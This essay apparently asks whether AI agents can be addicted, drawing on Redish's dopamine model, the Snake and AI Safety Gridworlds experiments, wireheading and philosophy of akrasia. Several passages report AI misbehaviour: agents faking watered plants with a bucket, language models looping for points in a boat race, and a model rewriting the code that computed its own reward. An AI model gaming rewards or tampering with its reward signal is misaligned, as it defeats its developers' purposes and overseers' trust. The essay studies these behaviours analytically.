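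For example, an agent might press a lever that always delivers food worth 10, with nothing further to gain afterwards. The agent has a learning rate of 0.5, no discounting and an initial estimate of 0. Its first error is 10, so the estimate rises to 5. The next error is 5, so the estimate rises to 7.5, then to 8.75, and so on towards 10, where the error is zero and learning stops.

The error also includes the value of the state the agent has just entered, which lets value spread backwards. If a light always comes on before the lever appears, the light gradually acquires value, although it is not itself a reward. *The serial blocking effect* (Mahmud, Petrov and colleagues, 2019) singles out two central claims of the theory: that learning depends on a prediction error, and that value moves back to the earliest reliable predictor of a reward.

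Dopamine cells in the brain seem to do something similar. Wolfram Schultz and his team found that these cells fire in bursts when an animal gets a surprising reward, but not when a cue has already predicted the reward. In 1996 Read Montague and colleagues recognised this pattern as the $\delta$ of temporal-difference learning.

### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

Cocaine raises dopamine by a direct chemical route, even when the user gets exactly what they expected. If dopamine carries the prediction error, the brain then registers a better-than-expected result every time. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, modelled this by having the drug add an amount $D$ to the error:

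$$\delta = \max\{\gamma^d\,[R(S_l) + V(S_l)] - V(S_k) + D,\; D\}.$$

The first term is the ordinary error plus $D$. Taking the maximum ensures that the error never falls below $D$, however high the estimate has already gone. With $D = 2$ and the other numbers as before, the estimates develop like this:

| Times taken | Estimated value of the food | Estimated value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
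| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 107.5 |

After the third use, the drug's estimated value rises by 1 each time, without limit. After thirteen uses it is 20.5, so the agent prefers the drug to a food reward of 20, although the drug still delivers a reward of only 10. Without the maximum in the formula, the error would be $12 - V$, which reaches zero when the estimate is 12, and the agent would value the drug like a food with a reward of 12.

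Redish simulated an agent choosing between a drug and an ordinary reward. The agent chose the drug more often as it gained experience with it, and less often when the alternative was larger. The second effect fits the partial success of treatments that reward abstinence with vouchers. Raising the cost also reduced drug choices, but only about half as steeply as it reduced choices of natural rewards. Unlike Becker and Murphy's rational addict, Redish's agent ends up choosing smaller rewards over larger ones.

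Redish thought it highly unlikely that value grows without bound, because the body compensates for a drug's effects. In one variant of the model, dopamine became 1% less effective with each use. All values stayed finite, and the simulated behaviour was similar. With this change, the drug's value in the example above would level off a little above 100.

A worse problem is that Redish's agent can't learn from harm that arrives with the drug, even on the first try. Suppose the first dose comes with a shock that reduces the reward by 50. The ordinary error is then −40, and adding $D$ makes it −38, but the agent uses the larger of −38 and 2, so the drug's value still goes up. Laboratory animals ignore such harm only after prolonged use, according to *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, which proposes a model with several levels of decision-making.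 In that model, the more abstract levels control early drug use and respond to punishment, while a strong preference for the drug builds up at lower levels.

The model also makes recovery too easy. If the lever stops delivering anything, its value halves with each press, so a value of 107.5, reached after a hundred uses, falls below 10 in four presses. Redish acknowledged that this simple decay doesn't describe animals well, since behaviour that has stopped in this way can come back.

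### The test with cocaine

Redish's model makes the unusual prediction that an effect called blocking should not occur with cocaine. If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, and then sees the light and hears a tone together before the same food, it learns little about the tone. The light already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from. With cocaine, the error in the model is never zero, so the animal should learn about the tone as well.

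Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this and found that blocking did occur with cocaine. Redish's later chapter describes a second test, in which Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats to press two levers for the same dose of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. On Redish's model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value, because even a small dose adds to the error, but the results did not fit this prediction either.

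A later experiment supported the model better. Jaffe and colleagues (2014) suspected that only some animals overvalue a drug, and tested rats for blocking with both food and nicotine. All the rats showed blocking with food and most showed it with nicotine, but those that responded most strongly to nicotine did not show it with nicotine. Redish regards this as exactly what his model predicts. His reading is fair, since most people who try a drug don't become addicted either. But the theory was restricted to a minority of animals after the first tests had failed, and nicotine is a different drug from cocaine. The evidence probably justifies keeping the model as an account of some addictions, but not as a general theory.

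*Disordered gambling* raises a different objection, which is that the model gives drugs a unique power to create addiction. A slot machine puts nothing into the player's bloodstream, so $D$ has no obvious source. In 2007, Redish and colleagues addressed gambling with a separate model, in which a simulated agent learned value from wins but treated losses as a sign that it was in a different kind of situation. A loss then need not reduce the value the agent attaches to the situation in which it won, much as a gambler may blame a bad night on the wrong table. This mechanism doesn't require a drug, so a program could have it too.

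### Wanting more without liking more

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review a rival theory that they first published in 1993. They argue that dopamine systems produce "wanting" for a reward, not the pleasure, or "liking", of having it. In vulnerable people, drugs make these systems oversensitive for a long time, so the person wants the drug more and more without liking it more. This "wanting" is called incentive salience, the pull that a cue or reward exerts. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that "wanting" is in quotation marks because the state need not involve a conscious goal.

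Part of the evidence comes from experiments in which Berridge and Robinson recorded rats' facial expressions of pleasure and disgust while changing their brain chemistry. Changing dopamine affected how strongly a reward reinforced behaviour but not the rats' expressions. Changing opioid signals did affect the expressions.

Redish observed that value in temporal-difference learning is closer to wanting than to liking, so a program can implement something like wanting. One simple design would multiply the drug's learned value by a factor that grows with use, and apply the factor only when the agent chooses. An agent that correctly values the drug at 10 and some food at 12 would then take the drug once the factor passed 1.2. Redish's agent takes the drug because it overestimates the drug's value, whereas this agent acts against its own correct estimate. That is closer to Watson's picture of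 a compulsive motive as one that operates independently of a person's values, if a stored number can count as a value at all.

It is harder to see what would play the part of liking, since nothing in the algorithm makes a reward pleasant.

### From plans to habits

Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins propose that addiction begins with voluntary drug use, which becomes habitual and then compulsive. *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* summarises their evidence that brain activity shifts at the same time from the lower (ventral) to the upper (dorsal) part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The account relies on the test with spoiled food, in which rats with little training stop pressing the lever but rats with long training carry on. Several studies suggest that cocaine, amphetamine and alcohol make behaviour more like that of the long-trained rats.

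A planning system predicts what pressing the lever will deliver and how good that would be now. A habit system stores only how good pressing the lever has been in the past. Many artificial learners have only the habit system. If a programmer made the cheese worthless overnight, such an agent would keep pressing until enough bad cheese had lowered the stored value. It would fail the rats' test even after very little training, so failing the test isn't evidence of addiction in such a machine. To reproduce the shift that Everitt and Robbins describe, an agent needs both systems and a drug that moves control from planning to habit. Piray and colleagues built such a model in 2010, in which drugs disrupt planning and speed up habit learning.

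The psychologist Lee Hogarth argues that the evidence for the habit account in people is weak. In his view, addicted people mostly take drugs as a goal-directed choice, because they value the drug highly, especially when they are distressed. Redish likewise notes in a later chapter that an addict who robs a convenience store to pay for drugs is not acting from habit. A defender of the habit account can reply that only the drug-taking has become habitual, and that people plan when something gets in the way. This seems possible, but then habit doesn't explain why they do so much to get the drug.

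Some evidence suggests that addiction involves several systems. When each dose requires twice as many lever presses as the last, rats will work harder for cocaine than for saccharin. Yet in Ahmed's experiments, the same rats chose saccharin over cocaine when offered both. A learner that stored a single value for each reward could not easily show both preferences. Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008), in *A unified framework for addiction*, accordingly treat addiction as the result of many possible vulnerabilities in decision-making, and Redish now calls it a symptom rather than a disease. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* is more sceptical of the whole family of models and suggests that they may be a poor match for addiction as people live it.

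Programmers could build any of these mechanisms into an artificial learner, but ordinary learners lack most of them. Redish's $D$ is the clearest case. A program normally calculates its prediction error from the reward and its own estimates. The error would persist only if something interfered with the calculation itself, and an unusually large reward does not do that.

### The Snake experiment

The best-known attempt to produce an addiction in an artificial learner, *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018), used the game of Snake. The player steers a constantly moving snake that grows when it eats. The game ends if the snake runs into a wall or itself, so a long snake is harder to keep alive. The paper's grid had 8 × 8 cells, and the snake started four cells long. The grid always held one healthy seed, worth 20 points and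 one cell of growth, and one "drug", worth $k$ times as many points and $u$ cells of growth.

The agent used Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. The discount factor was 0.9. The researchers compared three conditions:

| Condition | $k$ | $u$ | Points per drug | Points per cell of growth (seed: 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
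| Weak drug | 1.5 | 4 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Strong drug | 6 | 8 | 120 | 15 |

Behzadan and colleagues repeated the training 20 times in each condition, for up to 22,000 iterations, and ran each test 100 times. The baseline agents scored significantly higher than those in the two drug conditions and ate mostly seeds, hitting the worthless drug only by accident. Agents given the strong drug scored higher than those given the weak one. Both drug groups ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the researchers say the difference was not significant.

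They define addictive behaviour as the compulsive pursuit of short-term reward against the agent's core objective of maximising its long-term total. In their formal version, eating the drug leaves the agent in a state of lower value than the alternative does, but the agent's $Q$ for eating it is still higher. They derive a condition that is meant to guarantee this:

$$\frac{k-1}{\gamma} > n^2 - L_0,$$

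where $n$ is the side of the grid and $L_0$ the snake's starting length. The right-hand side is $64 - 4 = 60$, the number of seeds that would fill the board. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $k$ must therefore exceed 55. The researchers say that they chose $k = 6$ to satisfy the condition, but this gives a left-hand side of about 5.6, less than a tenth of what they need.

A second condition requires $k$ to be smaller than $u$. To meet both, a drug would have to add at least 56 cells to the snake, so a single dose would leave it filling at least 60 of the 64 cells. An agent could still become addicted without meeting the first condition, which is sufficient but not necessary. But the strong-drug run can't confirm the derivation, contrary to the researchers' claim.

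The formal definition has a deeper fault, which is that it counts some sensible choices as addiction. Suppose eating the drug brings 120 points now and 50 later, while eating a seed brings 20 now and 100 later. An agent that prefers the drug meets the definition because the drug leads to a state of lower value, but the drug gives 170 points in total and the seed only 120. When the first condition holds, the drug's extra points exceed the discounted value of everything the agent could gain in the rest of the game, so a well-informed agent ought to take the drug.

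Even in the actual experiment, eating drugs may have been reasonable for a poor player. A perfect player should prefer seeds, which give more points for each cell of growth. But an agent that tends to crash after a few meals has little use for the space that seeds save, and would gain more from one strong drug than from five seeds. The lower scores don't show addiction either, because the drugs also made the snake longer and the game harder. A condition in which the drug lengthened the snake but gave no points would have separated the effect of the points from the effect of the added length.

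The drug also lacks the uncancellable error that makes Redish's model a model of addiction. Behzadan and colleagues explain that error, but their own drug is just a larger reward, whose value a Q-learner can learn correctly. A better description of the result is a poor local optimum, a way of playing that small changes don't improve, although a very different way would score more. The researchers suggest this themselves and add that more random exploration could fix it. An addicted person often knows the better course and may have followed it for years, whereas an agent in a local optimum typically hasn't discovered the better strategy. The researchers did not test whether the agents would keep eating drugs after enough experience of doing without them.

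### Whisky and gold

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a paper from DeepMind, presents a set of simple grid environments for testing whether agents behave safely. In one of them, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a gold coin and loses a point for every step. On the way it can earn 5 points by drinking a flask of whisky, but after that it moves at random 90% of the time, so it takes much longer to reach the gold.

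Whether the agent drinks depends on how it learns. Q-learning updates its estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s', a),$$

which assumes that the agent will take the best action in the next state $s'$. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses $r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$ instead, where $a'$ is the action the agent really takes next. Suppose the gold is four steps beyond the flask. Q-learning values the drink at about $5 + 50 - 4 = 51$, as though the agent could walk straight there, while Sarsa takes the staggering into account. In the experiment the Q-learning agent drank and the Sarsa agent learned to walk around the flask. Leike and colleagues also found that the Q-learning agent quickly gave up whisky if it learned from three real steps at a time instead of one.

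After drinking, this agent loses control of its movements but not of its drinking. Being drunk doesn't strengthen its preference for whisky. It drinks because its algorithm doesn't account for how being drunk will affect it. The environment is therefore a better model of intoxication than of addiction. In a later version, *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shrank the grid to 4 × 2 and biased the random moves away from the gold, because wandering loses the agent little reward in such a small space.

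These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because their agents were small networks or tables of numbers that had no prior training. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, have since presented the whisky problem as a text grid to four language models, and all of them nearly solved it without further training. Their average scores ranged from 43.8 to 47.9. The top score exceeds the estimated maximum of about 45, so the figures are only a rough guide.

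*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) made the problem harder by calling the whisky an "item" worth 5 points and not mentioning its effect. Each model also had to write out its whole route in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both took the item when they had no chance to learn from the outcome. After one round of reflecting on their results, they avoided it, even when the only feedback was their score. Their mistake came from missing information and feedback corrected it, whereas people with an addiction typically continue after learning what the substance does to them.

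### Wireheading

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work to stimulate certain parts of their own brains electrically. In such experiments, animals kept stimulating themselves even when it meant passing up many other rewards. AI researchers call the machine equivalent wireheading, in which an agent gets its reward by manipulating the reward signal instead of achieving what the signal was meant to measure. Yampolskiy has argued that wireheading is also common in people, and that drug addiction is an example.

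Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a machine version in 2011, the delusion box, which lets an agent alter its own observations. If the agent's reward depends on what it observes, the most rewarding policy is to enter the box and make everything look perfect. Leike and colleagues report that Ring and Orseau showed any reinforcement learning agent would be vulnerable to this. The gridworlds include a milder version, in which an agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. The agent can put a bucket over its head, which makes all the plants look watered. Both agents that Leike and colleagues trained learned to use the bucket.

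A wireheading agent resembles an addict in pursuing a signal that no longer indicates the good it used to indicate. But the agent is still maximising the quantity its algorithm is designed to maximise. Its behaviour defeats the designer's purpose, but it is unclear whether the agent has a purpose of its own to defeat, since it is disputed whether trained systems want reward at all. Its learning can also work perfectly. If a wire gives the agent a reward of 1,000, it will learn that the wire is worth 1,000, and its estimate will stop rising. In Redish's model, the drug acts on the prediction error instead of the reward, so the agent never stops overvaluing the drug.

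Reward hacking, where an agent scores well without doing the task, can look more like addiction because it is so repetitive. In the gridworlds' boat race, an agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It is supposed to sail around the track, but it can earn as many points by moving back and forth over one tile. Çağatan and Zhao found that GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, fell into this loop and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been oscillating.

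Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller language models on the race by reinforcement learning, and all of them settled into the loop. Choosing words more randomly, keeping a longer record of past moves and giving finer feedback on single steps did not fix this kind of failure in their tests. They attribute it to a lack of exploration, since the models found the loop immediately and never tried a lap. The larger trained models also lost few points by looping. They earned about 22 on the measure visible to them, while another model that did complete laps averaged 24. Like the Snake agents, these models seem to have stopped at a local optimum.

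In a version of the same race in Gallego's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sailed the right way by default, but in the median run it ended up sailing the wrong way after reflecting only on its rewards. Gallego calls this reward hacking, although reward hacking should raise the visible reward, which here fell from 10 to −5. Continuing at a loss is one of the behavioural signs of addiction, but with only three rounds of play, a mistaken theory about the game is a simpler explanation.

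GPT-5-mini's comment on its own oscillation is the closest these experiments come to a conflict between judgement and behaviour. But Çağatan and Zhao had deliberately left the purpose of the race out of the instructions, so the model could detect that it was going back and forth without having any basis for judging that it should do something else.

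## Does a machine have interests or judgements that a compulsion could defeat?

If addiction is action against one's own interest or judgement, a system that has neither can malfunction without being addicted. A washing machine that keeps filling until it floods the kitchen is broken but not addicted, because it fails only by its owner's standard. A drinker who keeps buying bottles acts against her own judgement, because she thinks she should stop, and against her own interest, because the drinking is ruining her health. GPT-5-mini may have had no interest or judgement to act against when it looped in the boat race without knowing what the race was for.

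A person can act against his interest without acting against his judgement, as a smoker in 1920 did if he had never heard of lung cancer. He might have been addicted, but it would have been hard to tell before he had a reason to stop.

Several things might count as a machine's interests or judgements: what its designers intended, the reward used in training, the values it states, the preferences its choices suggest, the goals it would endorse on reflection, and its welfare. Its behaviour can conflict with any of these, but the conflict matters for addiction only if both sides of it belong to the machine.

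### The designer's intention and the training reward

A conflict between an AI system's behaviour and its designer's intention is external to the system. The gridworld agent that put a bucket over its head defeated its designers' purpose of keeping tomatoes watered, but that was never the agent's own purpose. Similarly, natural selection favoured a liking for sex because sex led to children, yet a couple who use contraception aren't acting against their own judgement. The designer's intention can matter indirectly, if training gives the model the same aim. Behaviour that defeats this aim then conflicts with something internal to the model, as it would if the model had acquired the aim by accident.

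The training reward looks like a more promising candidate for a machine's interest, since the whole learning process works to increase it, but there is a simple argument that an agent that cares only about reward can't be addicted to it. An agent whose only aim is to get the largest total reward it can acts against its own interest only when it gets less reward than it could have had. If it repeats a behaviour because that brings the most reward, it has no other aim for the behaviour to defeat. Similarly, someone who wants nothing but money can't go against his own wishes by getting richer. The argument also covers wireheading, because an agent with this aim that seizes control of its reward signal has obtained what it wanted.

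This only rules out addiction to reward itself. An agent that aims at reward could still be drawn to something that brings little reward. If it estimated that one tile was worth 10 points and another was worth 1, but a cue kept pulling it to the second, it would be failing by its own standard. Redish's simulated agent is more like the smoker of 1920 than the drinker, because it overestimates the value of its drug and acts on that estimate.

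Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, attacked the argument's starting point in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He was writing about AI risk, not addiction, and his target was the assumption that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will want reward. A common training method changes the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

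where $R$ is the reward that followed action $a$, $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the last term is the direction in which the weights must move to make the action more likely. An action that earned more than the baseline becomes more likely, and one that earned less becomes less likely. The reward affects how the weights move, but the policy chooses its actions from the state alone and need not represent reward at all. Turner concluded that reward shapes an agent's thinking without necessarily becoming what the agent wants.

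A model that gets a reward whenever its code passes an automatic test might, after training, want to write working code, to pass tests, or to get reward. It might also want nothing and just have many good coding habits. As long as only working code passes the test, all four kinds of model earn the same reward, so the reward can't favour one over the others. They would behave differently if they could edit the test. People are a partial parallel. The brain also learns from something like reward, yet many people refuse heroin even though they believe it would feel wonderful.

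Replies to Turner mostly accept his point about this kind of update but dispute how widely it applies. Some agents plan by predicting the reward of each possible action and choosing the one with the highest predicted reward, so reward affects their choices. A capable language model might also work out what its training rewards and aim for that, and training would tend to strengthen this policy because it scores well on every task. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, and in rare cases it then rewrote the code that computed its own reward. The model may have learned a general habit of cheating instead of a desire for reward. Turner had already allowed that an agent could come to want reward, and denied only that we should expect it by default.

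The training reward is a poor standard for detecting addiction, whether or not models want reward. A model that wants reward isn't acting against its interest by pursuing it, and if a model doesn't want reward, only the developer loses when the model misses out on it. Turner's view leaves more room for addiction than the simple argument, because a policy with several aims could have one that defeats the others. For example, a model that cared about working code might be so strongly drawn to passing tests that it kept breaking the code to pass them.

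### What a model says, chooses and endorses

A language model can easily state a judgement that conflicts with its behaviour. It might write "I should stop while I still have $60" and then bet the $60. The philosopher R. M. Hare would have denied that the model held this judgement, because he thought nobody can do one thing while genuinely and fully holding that they ought to do another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* compares this view with that of Socrates. Hare's view seems too strict for people, since it rules out akrasia. A weaker version suits language models better, namely that a sentence is good evidence of a judgement only if the judgement has some effect besides producing the sentence.

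In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) sets out what it would take for an AI agent to have a related condition, in which it believes something while judging that the belief is unjustified. For example, an agent might report that a piece of software has a security flaw and then, when asked about its evidence, say that its analysis doesn't support the conclusion. Agolli points out that these may just be two sentences produced by two different prompts, rather than a belief and a judgement about it. The conclusion counts as a belief if the agent uses it as a premise in further reasoning and acts on it, and the criticism counts as a judgement if it governs how the agent reports the conclusion and whether it asks for the conclusion to be checked. Agolli adds that each should be able to change without the other.

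By this standard, the gambling model's "I should stop" would have to affect what the model does. It might lead the model to warn the user about the losses, or to ask for a lower limit in the next game, yet fail to stop the current bet, in which case the conflict would be internal.

When a model acts against its own judgement, the judgement may still be what is wrong. Agolli gives an example of an agent with 1,000 conclusions that a reliable critic has warned against. The agent's assessment of its own reasoning is right about 920 of them. The agent keeps 101 conclusions that this assessment rejects. The assessment is wrong about 57 of those, which the agent kept because it was responding to a sign of good reasoning that the assessment couldn't use. The agent would do worse if it always followed its assessment. The numbers are invented and concern beliefs, but the point probably applies to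 actions too. A model that judges that it should refuse a harmless request, but helps anyway, may be acting well. Compulsion therefore also requires a good reason to stop. The slot machine's poor odds are such a reason, if the model has any interest in the money.

We could infer a model's preferences from its choices instead of from what it says, but Crook notes in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that every uncoerced act would then satisfy a preference by definition. A model that bet its last $60 would have preferred to bet, and by the same reasoning no person has ever been addicted. The method works better if we compare choices made at different times. Suppose a model regularly pays $5 before a game to set a betting limit, then another $5 during the game to remove it. Both preferences come from the model's own choices, so the conflict is internal if the same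 agent made both. This pattern is not enough to establish addiction, since a hyperbolic discounter behaves the same way.

Crook identifies a person's interests with higher-order goals, such as health or a career, which people choose through deliberate reflection, re-evaluate from time to time and pursue over long periods. An act goes against such a goal if a reasonable alternative would have given a better chance of reaching it. This account fits the drinker well but simple machines badly. Crook rates a typical video recommender very low on the capacity to reflect on its goals. Such a system would be a wanton in Frankfurt's sense, so it could not lose control as he understood it.

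A language model can at least write out reflections. Its endorsements could provide an internal standard only if they stayed much the same when the question was reworded and shaped what the model did later. A single answer to "What do you value?" is weak evidence, because developers train models to answer such questions well. Reflective endorsement is the most demanding of these standards, and probably the closest to what people mean when they say that an addict acts against herself.

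### Beliefs, desires and wellbeing in language agents

All of this assumes that a machine could have judgements and desires. Williams (2026) says in *Do bots feel bad?* that many philosophers now take seriously the idea that existing models have beliefs, desires or intentions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) go further in *AI Wellbeing* and argue that some existing systems have wellbeing, so that things can go well or badly for them.

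Their main case is the language agent, a program that adds memory, goals and a way of acting to a language model. They use as examples the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a written life story. The program records what the inhabitant observes in a "memory stream", and the language model picks out the important memories, draws general conclusions from them and plans the next day. One inhabitant had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what they would like to do, and used their answers in its plans.

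According to one popular theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. According to another, an agent has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour. The party planner seems to qualify under both. Other theories require conscious experience. According to one of these, desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened, which would exclude an unconscious machine. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if intelligent aliens arrived, we could know that they had beliefs and desires while still unsure whether they were conscious.

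Addiction is harder for these theories to accommodate than party planning. An inhabitant of Smallville might gamble away its wages every night even though its file contains the sentence "You desire to save money". If desires are dispositions to act, or whatever makes sense of the behaviour, we would naturally conclude that it wants to gamble and doesn't want to save, whatever the file contains. The desire to save would have to show in its other behaviour. For example, it might take extra shifts, hide cash from itself and turn down expensive invitations, and fail only when it passes the casino. Donald Davidson held that behaviour must be largely rational for us to find beliefs and desires in it, but he also defended the possibility of weakness of will. A language agent with a varied life could in principle act rationally enough overall to meet his requirement. A model in a ten-round slot-machine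 game has probably done too little for anyone to find two opposed desires in it.

Whether gambling is bad for the agent depends on what wellbeing is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider three kinds of theory. According to hedonism, wellbeing is pleasure and the absence of pain; according to desire theories, it is getting what one wants; and according to objective list theories, it includes goods such as knowledge or friendship, whether or not anyone wants them. An agent that dropped its friends for the slot machine would be worse off under an objective list theory that includes friendship.

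On a simple desire theory, addiction might even be good for the agent. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone giving you a drug that causes no pleasure but makes you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which you can always get. You satisfy an intense desire every day, yet your life doesn't seem to be going better. Parfit suggested counting only a person's preferences about how their life goes as a whole. This version of the theory can explain why addiction is bad for someone, but for it to be bad for a machine, the machine would need preferences about its own future, and few of the agents in these experiments have much of a future.

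Whether a machine is conscious matters most under hedonism. On a widely held view that Williams describes, an entity has interests we should consider if it has conscious experiences that feel good or bad. Functional valence, an internal state that plays the causal role of pleasure or displeasure, would be necessary for such experiences but not sufficient. Several experiments have looked for such states, but none has settled whether they are felt. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that wellbeing doesn't require consciousness.

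When a system's behaviour reduces its own welfare, the conflict is internal in one sense, because the system itself is harmed. But the same was true of a smoker in 1920 who didn't know that smoking was harmful. To be acting compulsively, the system must also register the harm and judge the behaviour worse because of it.

### Akrasia as a formal property of a robot

*Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues, 2014) tries to define this kind of conflict for a machine. It argues that only persons can suffer from real akrasia, because only persons are conscious in the full sense, and that robots can't be persons. But it also argues that a badly engineered robot could have a purely "intellectual" version. The definition, which *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) reproduces, has eight conditions. In these, $a_o$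 is the act the agent ought to do and $a_f$ is the forbidden act it does instead.

| Condition | Could a language model meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. It believes it ought to do $a_o$ | Yes, if a stated judgement that affects its other behaviour is a belief |
| 2. It desires to do $a_f$ | Yes, if a steady tendency towards the act is a desire |
| 3. Doing $a_f$ rules out doing $a_o$ | Yes: placing a bet rules out stopping this round |
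| 4. It knows this | Probably, since it can usually reason from the fact |
| 5. At the time, the desire overrides the belief | Unclear, because both would have to be active at once |
| 6. It does $a_f$ | Yes |
| 7. It does $a_f$ because of the desire | Possibly, but the desire is hard to isolate |
| 8. It later believes it ought to have done $a_o$ | It can easily say so, which is weak evidence |

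A model's apology for gambling is weak evidence that it gambled against its own judgement. Agolli notes that models also abandon correct answers when a user challenges them, so the model may have apologised only because it predicted that the user wanted an apology.

The formal version of condition 7 is a test with and without the desire. If $D$ is the desire and $\Gamma$ is the rest of what the robot has stored, then

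$$\Gamma \cup \{D\} \vdash a_f \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Gamma \setminus \{D\} \nvdash a_f,$$

where $\vdash$ means that the robot's logic can derive the act from what is on the left. In a robot that reasons by logic, an engineer can delete the desire and check. A language model has no such line to delete. The nearest equivalent is to suppress a direction in its activations and see whether the behaviour stops, but a direction that changes betting needn't be a desire. It might be the model's estimate of its chance of winning.

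Condition 5 loses most of its content in the formal version, which requires only that the robot intend $a_f$ and not intend $a_o$. The belief in condition 1 is also tied to the time when the robot reasons, which can be before it acts. As written, the formulas could therefore fit a robot that believed in the morning that it should stop, had lost the belief by noon when it acted, and regretted the act in the evening. *Two Varieties of Akrasia* (Thero, 2024) separates this case from the one Bringsjord and colleagues had in mind. Thero, who also worked on the 2014 paper, calls akrasia "Greek" when desire distorts the agent's belief or shuts off access to it, and "Augustinian" when the agent keeps the belief and acts against it anyway. The 2014 definition is meant to capture the Augustinian kind.

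A language model could fall outside both. If it wrote "stop at $50" early in a very long context and no longer takes account of it 300 rounds later, it has lost access to its judgement, but the cause may be the length of the text rather than a desire.

The definition also doesn't distinguish compulsion from ordinary weakness of will, and a single act can satisfy it, whereas addiction requires a lasting pattern. Bringsjord and colleagues rate the strength of a desire from 1 to 5, with 5 as irresistible, but none of the eight conditions includes strength, so they would apply equally to the cake-eater and the kleptomaniac.

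In the researchers' demonstration, a small humanoid robot called Robert has orders to detain any "sparkbot" it finds. Sparkbots have injured it before, and it has acquired a desire to destroy them. It proves that it ought not to destroy its prisoner, then destroys it anyway. In a second run, an ethical control system tied to the robot's operating system stops it from doing so. The researchers attribute the failure to how Robert was engineered. It started out with a self-defence module, and its handlers later added one for managing prisoners, which they thought was safe. It isn't obvious that such a robot acts against *itself*, since one could equally say that two programs gave opposite instructions and the wrong one prevailed.

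### Which thing would be the addict?

The same doubt arises for language models, because the thing that would have the addiction could be the weights, a single conversation or the persona.

A model's weights can last for months and carry the tendencies training produced, but they do nothing until a program runs them on a text, and they serve many conversations at once. Suppose the same weights play 1,000 slot-machine games, and the model bets everything in 200 of them and stops early in the other 800. The weights have a tendency to produce a ruinous game one time in five, but no single agent has tried to stop and failed 200 times. That tendency is closer to an inherited risk of addiction than to an addiction.

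A single conversation can contain the judgement, the bets and the losses, so judgement and action can conflict within it. A conversation can therefore reasonably be said to show akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. But most conversations are short and usually leave no trace in the next one, which makes a conversation a poor candidate for addiction unless it belongs to an agent that runs for weeks.

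The assistant persona returns in each conversation with much the same stated values, so it could supply the settled view that an addict departs from and returns to. But a single instruction can replace it with the persona of a ruined gambler. Sebo (2014), in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, argues that someone can do what she thinks is best for "part of me" while acting against what she thinks is best for "me". One could treat the gambler as a part of the model and the helpful assistant as the whole. However, a person's parts share a body and a life, so if one part drinks, the whole person has the hangover. The assistant and the gambler share only weights, and the gambler's losses don't follow the assistant into its next conversation.

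The best candidate for a machine with interests or judgements that a compulsion could defeat is probably a language agent that keeps both a persona and a memory over many sessions. If it gambles, its memory holds both its resolutions and its losses, and affects what it does next. Even then, it is hard to say exactly what has the interests or the compulsion. A developer could replace the language model with a newer one but keep the persona and memory. If the new model read months of entries about the agent's gambling and stopped gambling, the old model's weights must have contributed to the problem.

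### Role-play and the denial of mental states

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in *Role play with large language models* (2023), recommend describing a chatbot as playing a character instead of crediting it with the character's beliefs and desires. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a person thinks of an object at the start, but a language model may not have settled on one. If you ask it to reveal the object and then regenerate the reply, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

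A model that seems addicted to gambling could write "I know I should stop, but I can't" and place another bet. If the same step is run again, it may write "I'm stopping here" and stop. It seems wrong to say that a craving defeated the model's judgement the first time, because the text up to that point was consistent with two different characters, one who keeps betting and one who stops.

This objection applies to any experiment that relies on what a model says about itself, but it has limits. A person under strong temptation might also have either resisted or given in, so variation alone doesn't show that there was no temptation. Role-play is also a better explanation in some settings than in others. A model in a casino game may be continuing one of the thousands of stories about ruined gamblers, but a model that repeats a failing command for hours in a dull programming task has no such story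 to follow.

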